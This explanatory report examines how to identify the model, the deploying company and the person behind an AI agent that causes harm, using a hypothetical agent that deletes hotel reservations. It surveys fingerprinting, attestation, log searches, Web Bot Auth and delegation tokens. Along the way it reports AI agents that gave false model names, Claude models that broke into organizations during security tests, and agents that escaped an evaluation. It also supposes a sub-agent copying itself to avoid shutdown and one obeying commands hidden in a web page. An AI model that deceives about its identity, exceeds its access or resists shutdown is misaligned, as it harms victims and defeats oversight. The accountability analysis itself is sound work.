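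Resellers make it harder to identify a model and its provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't. It found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, and 15 of the 17 were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. It also tested eight models from each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked like those of a different model from the one advertised. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

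A reseller of this kind calls the real model with its own key, so the developer's records show the reseller as the customer and don't include the travel company. An honest wrapper, a product that adds its own interface or instructions to another firm's model, can leave the same gap in those records.

A fine-tuned model is made when one party trains another's published weights further. If the travel company did this with its old booking records, the new training might have caused the Lisbon error, and the base model's developer would know nothing about it. A routing product might use one firm's model to plan the bookings and a cheaper model from another firm to carry them out. The second model would then have made the deletion while following the first model's plan. An investigator would need the model's name for every call, since the product's name covers both models.

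### A signed statement from the provider

In the most direct method, the provider's server adds the model's name and the time to the model's response and signs the result with a secret key. The agent sends this signed response with its request, and the supplier checks the signature against the provider's published key. If the check succeeds, the supplier has the name of the provider and the model version.

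Forging the signature without the key is practically impossible, but the signed statement can still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model ran, objects that the receipt comes from the party a suspicious customer wants to check. The objection is weaker in the supplier's case, since a firm gains little by falsely claiming that its model caused a deletion. But a reseller can also sign receipts, and it may not know which model its source ran.

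If an outside body signs instead, the supplier has to trust that body. Ramil and colleagues discuss a scheme in which an agent's credential contains a hash of its model, and an outside issuer certifies the hash. An attacker who took over the issuer could certify a different model, and the scheme doesn't check what is actually running.

A receipt also covers only the text that the model wrote, but the supplier receives a request that the agent's software built from that text. If the model wrote out the deletion request in full, the supplier can compare that text with the request it received. If the model wrote a short script that generated thousands of requests, the supplier also needs the script.

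### Hardware attestation

SPIRE's attestation identifies a running process but not the weights inside it. Attestation of inference (running a model to get its output) tries to identify the weights too, using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The protected area measures the software and weights it loads, and the chip signs a report of those measurements with a key that traces back to its maker. The verifier needs the chip maker's public key to check the signature and a reference hash of the model to compare with the reported one.

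A hash check shows whether a file is identical to a reference file, and it cannot detect near matches. It easily recognizes an untouched copy of an open-weight model, but the travel company's fine-tuned version would match nothing unless the company had published its hash. With a closed model, only the developer can supply the reference hash, so the check shows that the model is the one the developer registered under that name.

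The error rate depends on whether someone can break the hardware, which is hard to measure in a laboratory test. *FlashProve-Next* points out that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. Attestation also requires particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) reduces how much hardware the verifier must trust by having a protected processor check the work of an ordinary graphics chip.

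A provider could instead attach a mathematical proof that a given model produced the output. The most efficient full system that *FlashProve-Next* identifies takes 71 to 93 times as long per chip as a normal server takes to read in the prompt. It also proves the result for a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, so an honest provider whose faster version gives a slightly different answer can't produce a proof. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report a much faster scheme that adds 0.97% to the provider's running time and 0.12% to the checker's, but they measured this on LLaMA 2, an open-weight model from 2023.

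All of these checks need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which an attacker has no reason to give.

### Fingerprinting from outputs

Models differ in word choice, phrasing and the details they include, and fingerprinting uses those differences to identify a model without the provider's help. LLMmap, from 2024, sends eight fixed questions to an application, and a trained classifier compares the answers with those of known models and names the closest match. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap was right more than 95% of the time across 42 model versions.

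*Model Equality Testing* (2024) addresses a narrower question, which is whether a service gives the same spread of answers as a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. The test has four steps:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy, and collects many answers from each.
2. The tester measures the gap between the two sets. Let k(x, y) be the similarity of two answers, such as how many characters match position by position. If s and s′ are answers from the service, and t and t′ are answers from the trusted copy, the squared gap is the average of k(s, s′) plus the average of k(t, t′) minus twice the average of k(s, t). When both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the gap is close to zero.
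3. The tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the gap again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a gap can arise by luck.
4. The p-value is the share of random gaps at least as large as the real one. If 12 of the 1,000 are that large, the p-value is 0.012, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the tester concludes that the service is running something different.

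The test doesn't name the substitute, and a failure to find a difference doesn't prove that the models are the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on six services they had built, three that ran the claimed model and three that ran a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged a service running the claimed model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. The corresponding rates for Model Equality Testing were 4.67% and 18.67%.

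Tests can perform much worse when the difference between models is subtle. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that equality testing had less than a 20% chance of detecting a compressed version of a small model, and usually about 5%, roughly the false-alarm rate. It also found large differences between genuine copies of one model at different hosts, because their serving software differed. Another method, which uses the number of tokens (word fragments) a service reports for a prompt, looked perfect during development. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that, on services set aside for a final test, the method could give an answer for only half of the pairs, and among those it recognized only half of the related models.

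Fixed questions fail partly because most applications give the model a system prompt, a long set of standing instructions that changes its answers. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) uses the service's own answers instead. It asks the service a question that suits its business, gives the first part of the reply to each candidate model, and compares how each one continues with the original. It also asks every candidate the original question, then asks the service and the candidates a follow-up. It picks the candidate with the highest total similarity to the service. Across 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, this identified the right model 80.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% for LLMmap and 7.5% for Model Equality Testing, which was designed to compare two models, not to pick one from a list. The 27 candidates included no flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the figure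 may not hold for the strongest systems.

Other fingerprints trace a model's ancestry, which helps establish who trained a fine-tuned model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts for which the base model prefers one of two possible first words of its answer. If a suspect model makes the same choices much more often than unrelated models do, it probably descends from that base. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each question slightly and compares how the two models' answers shift.

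#### When the victim can't ask questions

The supplier is in a worse position than any of these testers. It can't ask the Lisbon sub-agent eight questions, because it sees only the requests that reach its booking system.

Websites can still get some evidence of which model an agent runs on from its behavior. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of agents running on 14 models. Their classifier scored up to 96% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false matches, but only 45% for the hardest model to identify on one shopping task. The results depended heavily on the harness, the software that wraps a model and gives it tools. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, but scores rose to between 74% and 81% when the training data covered both. It was also difficult to recognize when an agent was running on a model outside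 the 14.

A defender can get more information by preparing a trap. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that appear to hold valuable passwords. To get the passwords, an attacking agent has to name its model and write some ordinary text, such as an entry in a maintenance log. The system uses the stated name if it looks genuine and otherwise compares the writing with samples from known models. On two of the decoys, it picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of attacks. When it used the writing alone, it was right only about half the time.

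Even when nobody had told the agent to lie, it gave at least one false name in about a third of the attacks. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired Claude model. The researchers therefore ignore a list of names that agents commonly give falsely. When they instructed agents to use a false name, the stated names were right in only 8% of attacks, down from 95%.

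The trap works only if the defender sets it up before the attack and the agent takes the bait. The room supplier, which has only a log of deletion requests, would have much less evidence. Even a long log may not be enough to identify the model. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had recorded more than 17,000 of its intruder's actions but still couldn't tell which model was behind them, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

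### Searching the provider's logs

If a provider keeps records of the calls to its model, it can search them for an action that a victim reports. The supplier would need to provide three kinds of information:

- **Time.** The start and end of the incident, with the time zone, since the provider may handle an enormous number of calls in an hour.
- **Target.** The web addresses, server names and accounts that the agent touched.
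- **Distinctive strings.** Text that is unlikely to appear anywhere else, such as a reservation number or an error message with a unique code.

The provider searches its records from the relevant hours for the target and the strings, then traces any match to a session and a customer account. Someone also has to read the session, because a match may be innocent. For example, the supplier's own engineer might have pasted the error message into the same model to ask for help. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its intruder's commands with hosted models, so searching those providers' records for the commands could have led to Hugging Face itself.

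The best strings are often ones the supplier's system sent to the agent, because the agent's software usually passes such replies to the model, where the provider can record them. In July 2026, stolen passwords and keys, a server name and a shared storage account let OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations.

A search can also miss the right session. If the Lisbon sub-agent wrote a script that deleted every reservation in a range, most of the reservation numbers would never appear in the model's text. Pasquini and colleagues found that some harnesses replace the middle of a password or key with dots before the model sees it, so a search for the whole key would miss those sessions.

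Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during the company's own security tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest dated from April, and the review took place in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search and a fourth case, from January, that came to light only in August. Anthropic was searching records it had kept of its own tests, and a search through customers' records would probably be harder.

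#### When the records are gone

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or others from harm. A victim who reports an incident within 30 days may therefore be able to have the relevant records preserved.

Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company doesn't retain eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. If the travel company had such a contract, a search for the supplier's strings would find nothing, even an hour after the deletions. Billing records might show that the travel company's account was active at the time, but many other accounts would have been too.

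Zero retention also makes it harder to notice an attack spread over many requests. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, while its existing safety checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. In August 2026 it previewed a system meant to connect interactions while maintaining zero retention. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reason to want zero retention, since they may be unable to use a service that stores the data they send.

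#### One account, many victims

Suppose a thief uses one model account to run agents against 50 room suppliers and sends each agent's traffic through a different rented server. Each supplier sees a few strange requests from an unfamiliar address and may decide they aren't worth reporting. The model provider sees 50 sessions with similar instructions on one account, so one supplier's report could lead it to the other 49 sessions.

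By comparing its records, Anthropic could see that four of the six runs had reached the same organization. According to the news site The State of AI, two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they couldn't have reported them.

The provider loses this advantage if the thief spreads the work over several providers, because each sees only part of it, as each victim does. If the thief buys through a reseller, the developer sees one account in which the thief's sessions are mixed with those of other customers. Only the reseller can separate them, and it may not have kept records.

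### When the weights are public

The main limit is that identifying an open-weight model doesn't lead to anyone who can stop it. If the supplier proves that the deletions came from an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, it knows who trained the model, but that developer has no records to check or account to suspend, and can't recall the copy.

When hosted models refused to process the attack commands from the July intrusion, Hugging Face analyzed them on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face notes that the analysis therefore sent none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside its systems. Attackers who run the model on their own machines also keep their prompts and plans from the model's developer.

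Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers, which creates an intermediate case. These hosts have accounts and may have logs, as a closed model's provider does. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators identified a DeepSeek model and its harness from files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. The model's name alone wouldn't show whether the attacker was using DeepSeek's own service, another host or a private machine. A fingerprint wouldn't show this either, since the same weights should give much the same answers wherever they run. The supplier could ask each likely host to search its logs, but if none finds a match, the model may be on a private machine or the records may have expired.

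Public weights make a model easier to identify because anyone can run a trusted copy for comparison or compute the reference hash. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which ranks a service's answer against about 100 answers from a local copy, using the probabilities the copy assigns to each word. Testers can read these probabilities when they run the model themselves. An outsider usually can't do any of this with a closed model, and the provider could close the outsider's account.

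The developer of an open-weight model can still study the failure, warn other users and correct the next release. A law can also impose duties on the developer before it publishes the weights. But to stop the copy that is deleting reservations, the supplier has to find whoever controls the machine running it or block its requests as they arrive.

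## Verifying the organization that deploys the agent

The travel company can stop the Lisbon sub-agent whether the model behind it is hosted or open-weight, so the deploying organization is a natural default when someone has to answer for an agent. Supporters of this default make several arguments, some much stronger than others. They argue that an organization outlasts its agents, sets their permissions, keeps their logs and has someone who will respond at any hour. They also argue that a court or regulator can make the organization pay, and that naming it exposes no individual user.

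### How good is the case for the organization?

An organization nearly always outlasts its agents. The Lisbon sub-agent ran for minutes, but the travel company will probably still exist when the supplier's lawyers contact it. If a company dissolves, that normally leaves a public record.

The claim about permissions is mostly true. The travel company decided what its agents could buy, but the supplier's system let one customer delete other customers' reservations. Some companies also don't know which agents they have. Kalyanasundaram notes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that many agents run as browser plugins with broad permissions and no identity of their own, so a company can't list them or revoke their access through its identity system. An employee could start using one without the company deciding what it may do. Reid and colleagues add that a company controls the whole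 system only when its agents deal only with each other. When they deal with other organizations' agents, failures can arise that are outside any single company's control.

The travel company is also the only party that can keep the full record, from the employee's instructions to the actions of all 40 sub-agents. Setting up the agents with shared keys or employees' logins leaves gaps in that record. Kalyanasundaram proposes that every company name a person or team as the liable owner when it registers an agent, and check periodically that the agent still has one.

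The weakest claim is that a verified organization can be reached around the clock. An airline has staff on duty at 3 a.m., but a travel company with 12 employees may have only voicemail. A verified legal name helps the supplier file a lawsuit, but during an incident the supplier needs a phone number or address monitored by someone with the authority to shut the agents down.

A fine or lawsuit works only if the organization has money and a court can reach it. The public seems to expect companies to answer for their agents. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports a survey of 2,026 US adults in which 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. That phrase could mean either the deploying organization or the model provider. In a separate European survey, 43% would blame the AI provider if an agent's application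 to a bank failed.

Naming the travel company reveals almost nothing about the employee who gave the instructions. But naming a one-person consultancy can compromise its owner's privacy, because the business may be named after her and registered at her home address.

### From a domain to a legal entity

The easiest way to verify which company deploys an agent is to check that the company controls a domain, the name in a web address. A checker gives the company a random string and asks it to publish the string on its website or in the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Software can finish this check in seconds. The check gives the supplier a name it can recognize next time, but doesn't show which legal entity holds the domain. Anyone can register a domain that looks like the travel company's. The domain's registration records may identify its holder, but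 the public often can't see those details.

A certificate that names a verified legal entity is stronger proof. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to authenticate websites. For an "extended validation" certificate, the authority looks the company up in an official register, checks its address, and confirms that the person applying is authorized to do so. The certificate lists the company's legal name, place of registration, and registration number.

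Even a correct legal name can mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware. Every detail in Carroll's certificate was true, but a customer who saw only the name would probably have mistaken his company for the payments company. The supplier should therefore record the company's registration number and place of registration as well as its name.

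With the registration number, the supplier can look the company up in the business register, which usually shows whether it is active, when it was formed and who its directors are. The supplier can then trace the shareholders, through any parent companies, to the people who own or control it. How much the supplier can learn depends on the country. The UK publishes the names of people with significant control of a company. The EU's top court ruled in 2022 against giving the general public access to ownership registers, because of the owners' privacy, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to it. A full check can take days, which is reasonable before signing a contract but far too slow for a stranger's web request.

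The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that makes it easier to match a company across countries. Carroll's Stripe and the payments company would have different codes. Financial regulators introduced the LEI after they struggled during the 2008 crisis to work out which firms were exposed to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. An approved issuer checks the company against official records, and the company has to renew the code every year. The public entry includes the company's registration number and often the parent companies that include it in their accounts, but it usually doesn't name the human owners.

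Because the code is public, anyone can copy it into a message. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) addresses this with digital signatures. The foundation that oversees the LEI system authorizes issuers, and an issuer signs a credential that links a company's code to keys the company controls. The company can then sign credentials for people who act on its behalf, and a recipient can check the signatures back to the foundation. The same chain could end in a credential for an agent, if companies agreed on what that credential should contain.

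### One signed request

Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets automated programs sign their web requests, uses domain control. The current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. If the travel company adopted it, a request from the Lisbon sub-agent would work like this:

1. The travel company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in its agent software and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
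2. The agent software signs the request with the private key. It attaches the signature, a list of the parts it signed, an expiry time, and a web address that leads to the public key.
3. The supplier fetches the public key from the travel company's domain over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The supplier checks the signature against the key. The request is verified if everything matches and invalid if something doesn't. If the supplier can't get the key, perhaps because the travel company's website is down, the request is unverified, which isn't evidence of a forgery.
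5. The supplier decides what to do. It can admit, slow, block or simply log requests from that address.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key for a public key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. It also shows that whoever controls the address vouches for the key. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it had permission to make the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI was involved. If all 40 sub-agents use the same key, the supplier can't tell them apart.

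In a dispute, it matters a great deal which parts of a request the agent signed. The draft requires at least the domain of the website receiving the request and the address of the key. Suppose the Lisbon sub-agent signs only these parts when it requests a list of rooms. Anyone who obtained a copy of the signature, such as an intruder reading the supplier's logs, could attach it to a deletion request, which would pass verification until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute.

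If the supplier's log shows a deletion request with a minimum signature, the travel company can argue that someone else reused the signature. To rule that out as far as possible, the agent should also sign the type of request, the exact page or record it concerns, and a hash of its contents. The draft makes all of these optional. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned the method might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which should make a copied signature useless on any other connection.

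The protocol is best at letting a website recognize the same party again. The travel company can replace its keys without losing its record with the supplier, because its address stays the same. But if the supplier blocks that address, the company can set up another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest senders who want websites to recognize them.

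### How many agents sign their requests

Web Bot Auth is still a draft standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October. The group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, as Rijo reports. It was already behind schedule, since its specifications were due by April 30 and its operating advice by August 31, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

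Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026) lists OpenAI and Amazon among the companies whose agents already sign requests using the Web Bot Auth protocol, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among those that check signatures for websites. As of August, it still called the protocol "niche on the open web." Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* notes that Google still tells websites to rely mainly on older checks, such as whether a request comes from one of Google's known network addresses.

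With so few agents signing, a missing signature, like a missing AI disclosure, does little to help the supplier pick out attackers.

### When four companies are involved

So far the travel company has built and run its own agent. Suppose instead that company A supplies the model and company B runs the platform, including the servers and browser the agent uses. Company C, a booking specialist, writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools. The travel company, company D, pays C for the finished agent and gives the agent the login for the supplier's booking system.

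If the Lisbon sub-agent now deletes the reservations, the signature probably identifies B. Lee's *The age of agents* describes Cloudflare's approach, in which the platform signs requests from agents that many different users direct. Amazon's agent platform also signs with its own key, though Rijo reports that Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers. The supplier would have to ask B, whose records identify C, whose contract identifies D. If any of them fails to answer, the supplier may be unable to trace the deletion further.

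A request can carry more than one signature, so B and D could both sign. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through another company's remote browser, which adds its own signature. The website can verify both companies' keys and confirm that the browser forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent. But the signatures don't show whether Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a separate specification.

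Even with all four names, the supplier needs a rule for deciding which company should answer. The deploying organization is usually defined as the one that puts the agent to work and decides what it can do, but here D put the agent to work and C made most of those decisions.

| Rule | Who answers for the deletions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever signed the request | B | B didn't choose the agent's instructions |
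| Whoever set the agent's permissions | C, and D for sharing its login | The supplier can't see those settings |
| Whoever holds the account with the victim | D | Many victims have no account with anyone in the chain |
| All four together | Any of them | A may have to pay for mistakes it couldn't have prevented |

The signer rule is the quickest to apply because the supplier can check the signature itself, but if B had to pay for every accident, it would have good reason to turn away small or unusual customers. The permissions rule puts the cost on the companies best placed to prevent the next accident, but someone first has to collect and compare records from B, C and D. The account rule, a version of which is Delta's policy of holding customers responsible for agents in their accounts, gives the supplier a familiar party to sue. However, D may not know how to fix an agent it bought ready-made.

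It seems better to use one rule for responding to the emergency and another for deciding who pays. B would have to stop the agent that night and pass the complaint down the chain, and would itself be liable if it couldn't name its customer. The companies could later divide the cost according to who set which permissions. This only works if B signs its requests and knows who its customers are, so it would fail if there were an anonymous reseller between B and C.

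### What services ask for

Disputes over access give some evidence of what companies want when agents try to use their services. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, claiming that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, which offers a digital credential for proving that someone is a unique human, named Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase as companies that have blocked agents. A trustworthy signature would show which company an agent comes from, but a service might still not want the agent.

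Some services have reasons to refuse even a perfectly identified agent. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with ads on websites that are new to its network, according to the Korean version of its announcement, *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My site, my rules"). Those websites earn money when people look at the ads, so they have a reason to block an agent whoever runs it.

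Others want more than the company's name. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed the Trusted Agent Delegation framework. In Cloudflare's example, as described by Biometric Update, a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can ban only Ezra, so the other three clients lose their access too. A company whose agent serves thousands of people creates the same problem on a larger scale.

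Under the framework, a website could choose how much to require about an agent's user, from nothing for low-risk actions to a credential that identifies the user across all services, such as a government ID, for the riskiest. Between these, it could ask for an identifier that lasts for one session or one that stays with the user's account. When a website reports abuse, the company that operates the agent would have to act against the user responsible. Both sponsors could gain from wide adoption, since Cloudflare sells bot controls and Tools for Humanity offers one of the credentials, so the proposal is weaker evidence than a survey of websites would be. Still, it suggests that a verified organization is useful to a service mainly if it can identify the customer causing trouble and act against them.

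### Agents without a real company behind them

If Sarah runs her household assistant on her own computer, she is both the deploying organization and the person directing it, so identifying the deployer identifies her. She could buy a domain and sign the assistant's requests, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets websites track that person. She could instead use a hosted assistant, whose operator can answer complaints without giving out her name, or find an intermediary willing to vouch for the assistant she runs herself. If she does neither, websites may reasonably give her assistant tighter limits than a company's agent.

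Shell companies are a harder problem because they can pass most of these checks without giving false information. A thief can form a company with no money, buy a domain, and obtain a certificate that correctly names the company. Checking who owns the company can reveal the people behind it, but this depends on what the country records. The supplier can reduce its losses by limiting every new company to small orders and giving it no power to cancel anything, or by asking for a deposit or insurance. These measures make a shell company much less useful to a thief, though they don't reveal who the thief is.

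### Small developers and large gatekeepers

Signing a request is easy for a small developer because it takes only a domain, a key and a file on a website. Stronger proofs involve fees and paperwork, which would be a heavy burden if every agent needed them. Kalyanasundaram argues that the strength of a credential should depend on the risk of the task, so an agent that reads documents can use a simpler one than an agent that moves money. By the same reasoning, the supplier could accept proof of domain control from an agent that compares room prices, but require a verified legal entity behind an agent that cancels bookings.

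Getting onto an approved list can be harder than signing. Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* requires more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so a new agent would need that much traffic before it could get the listing that makes websites let it in. The copy of the policy consulted is undated, and the requirement may have changed. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare's directory now has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week.

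Another reasonable worry is how much control this gives a few large companies. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, and one of its engineers is an author of the standard. The company also checks signatures for websites, decides which bots to list as verified, and sets the defaults that many websites use. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but objects to a central program deciding which signers are widely trusted. According to Cloudflare's documentation, rejected applicants have to contact support to learn why. Montti's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers support another Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust.

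Defenders can answer that nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to use the protocol, since any developer with a domain can publish a key and any website can check it. Websites can also choose a different company to do the checking. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* says its customers decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified agent.

This works well for proving identity but less well for managing access. Many website owners will probably keep the default settings, so a small developer could prove exactly who it is and still be blocked from much of the web. Published reasons for rejection, a way to appeal, and several competing lists would all help.

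## Identifying the person who directs the agent

After verifying the travel company, the supplier still doesn't know which person there set the Lisbon sub-agent to work. "The person behind the agent" can mean the account holder, whoever gave the instruction, whoever approved the action, or whoever benefits from it.

### Four people in one company

Suppose the travel company's office manager opened its account with the room supplier, and the purchasing agent uses his login. A buyer tells the agent to reserve rooms in 40 cities. The company's software holds any large order until the finance manager approves it, and she approves the one for Lisbon. The sales director will get a bonus if the company has all its summer rooms by Friday.

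When the reservations disappear, the supplier's log shows the office manager's name, although he was on vacation. The model firm may have the text of the buyer's instruction, but not necessarily her name. The travel company's approval log shows the finance manager's name. No log connects the agent to the sales director, so an investigator would have to ask who stood to gain.

Only the buyer directs the agent. The office manager can change the password, but knowing his name doesn't reveal who used it. Similarly, Sarah's frequent-flyer account would identify Sarah even if her husband had given her assistant the order.

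The finance manager's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn of "prompt fatigue," in which people who get frequent requests approve them without reading them. If she approved 40 orders in ten minutes, she may not have read the Lisbon order. Her approval also covered only the purchase of rooms and did not extend to deleting other people's reservations.

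The sales director matters mainly if someone suspects the deletions were deliberate, for instance because they freed up rooms that competitors had booked. But he would also have earned his bonus from an honest booking, so the bonus is very weak evidence.

### When nobody directed the action

A person can start an agent without directing everything it later does. Suppose the buyer tells the purchasing agent in January to "keep our summer rooms as cheap as possible," and leaves the company in March. In June the agent cancels 300 rooms to rebook at a lower price, but the cheaper rooms sell out before it can book them. The agent was still following the buyer's instruction, but nobody decided to cancel the rooms or was watching when the agent did it.

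The gap is wider if the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers and users didn't intend. If the Lisbon sub-agent copied itself to a rented server to avoid being shut down, the buyer would be a useful witness, but she wouldn't have directed the copying. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts a similar case, in which agents escaped from a July 2026 evaluation set up by OpenAI's staff and reached Hugging Face's systems.

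The person directing an agent may also be missing from every record. If someone hid a command in a web page and the Lisbon sub-agent followed it, that person directed the deletions, but the travel company's logs would still point to the buyer.

A company can be liable even when no employee directed the action. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

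### How a person delegates authority to an agent

Authenticated delegation is a way for a person to give an agent limited authority that others can check. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. South and colleagues propose to build it on OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. In the purchasing case it would work like this:

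1. **The buyer signs in.** She logs in to an OpenID provider, which could be a company such as Google or the travel company's own login system. The provider issues a signed ID token with information about her, as it would for an ordinary login.
2. **She registers the agent.** The agent gets its own token, with at least a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its limitations and its links to other agents. An AI company could do this automatically when she creates the agent.
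3. **She sets the limits.** She might write, "Reserve rooms in Lisbon for July and August, but don't touch existing reservations." A language model turns this into fixed rules that ordinary software can enforce, and she checks them.
4. **She signs a delegation token.** It lists the limits, an expiry time and an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn permission. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each, so a thief can't attach her permission to a different agent.
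5. **The supplier checks the tokens.** It verifies the signatures, confirms that the three tokens belong together and haven't expired, and compares the agent's request with the limits.
6. **The record follows each handover.** If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent restates the limits in terms of its own system, such as "read-only access to this table." The buyer or the first agent approves that version, the approval goes into a log, and the second agent returns a receipt for what it did.

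The last step is the least developed. South and colleagues describe it with one example of two agents and don't specify a token for it. They also let the first agent approve the second agent's limits, which offers little protection if the first agent has gone wrong. For the record to stay intact through 40 handovers, each sub-agent's permission would need a signed link to the permission above it, back to the buyer's.

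These measures might not have saved the reservations. A supplier that checked every request against the buyer's limits would have refused the deletions, but a supplier that careful probably wouldn't have let one customer delete another's reservations in the first place. South and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme sometimes relies on the other party to enforce the limits.

The tokens would be more useful afterwards. They would show that the buyer had permitted only new reservations, which is good evidence that she didn't authorize the deletions. It isn't conclusive, since a dishonest buyer could sign a narrow permission and then type a very different instruction into the chat.

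A spending limit is harder to enforce when many agents share it. Suppose the company allows €100,000 in total, and each of the 40 sub-agents is about to spend €5,000. If they all check the balance at once, each sees €100,000 available, and together they spend €200,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes setting the money aside before giving the agent a credential that works for one purchase. It also proposes basing the agent's authority on the same company record that governs what employees may do. The agent could then keep working after the buyer left, because its authority would come from the company.

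Narrower systems of this kind already exist for payments. For example, Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorization to the contents of a particular transaction. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would address agents more generally by having NIST identify open protocols for delegating and withdrawing permission, or develop standards where none exist.

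### What the supplier learns

The supplier doesn't need to see everything that the OpenID provider knows about the buyer.

| Information | What the supplier learns | What the OpenID provider holds |
|---|---|---|
| Who the buyer is | An identifier, plus any details the provider releases | Her login details, and any identity documents it checked |
| What she permitted | The limits, the expiry time and, if she includes it, the purpose | The registration that links the agent to her |
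| Where else the agent goes | Nothing, unless services compare identifiers | The services where the agent signs in |
| What she told the agent | Nothing beyond the delegation token | Nothing, unless the provider is also the AI company |

How much the supplier can conclude depends on how carefully the provider checked the person's identity. South and colleagues would accept an ordinary email account, a company account or a stronger digital identity. With an email account, the token shows only that somebody could log in to it, and that may not be enough to find the person's legal name.

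The provider is itself a privacy risk because it can see which services a person's agents use. If the AI company is also the provider, as South and colleagues suggest it could be, it would see both the services and the person's conversations. Giving each service a different identifier for the person wouldn't change what the provider sees.

South and colleagues' alternative is the verifiable credential, a signed statement that the buyer or her agent can store and show without going through a central provider every time. With one, she could prove that she works for the travel company without revealing her name. The tools for renewing and cancelling these credentials are less mature than those for ordinary logins.

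### Starting every chain with a human

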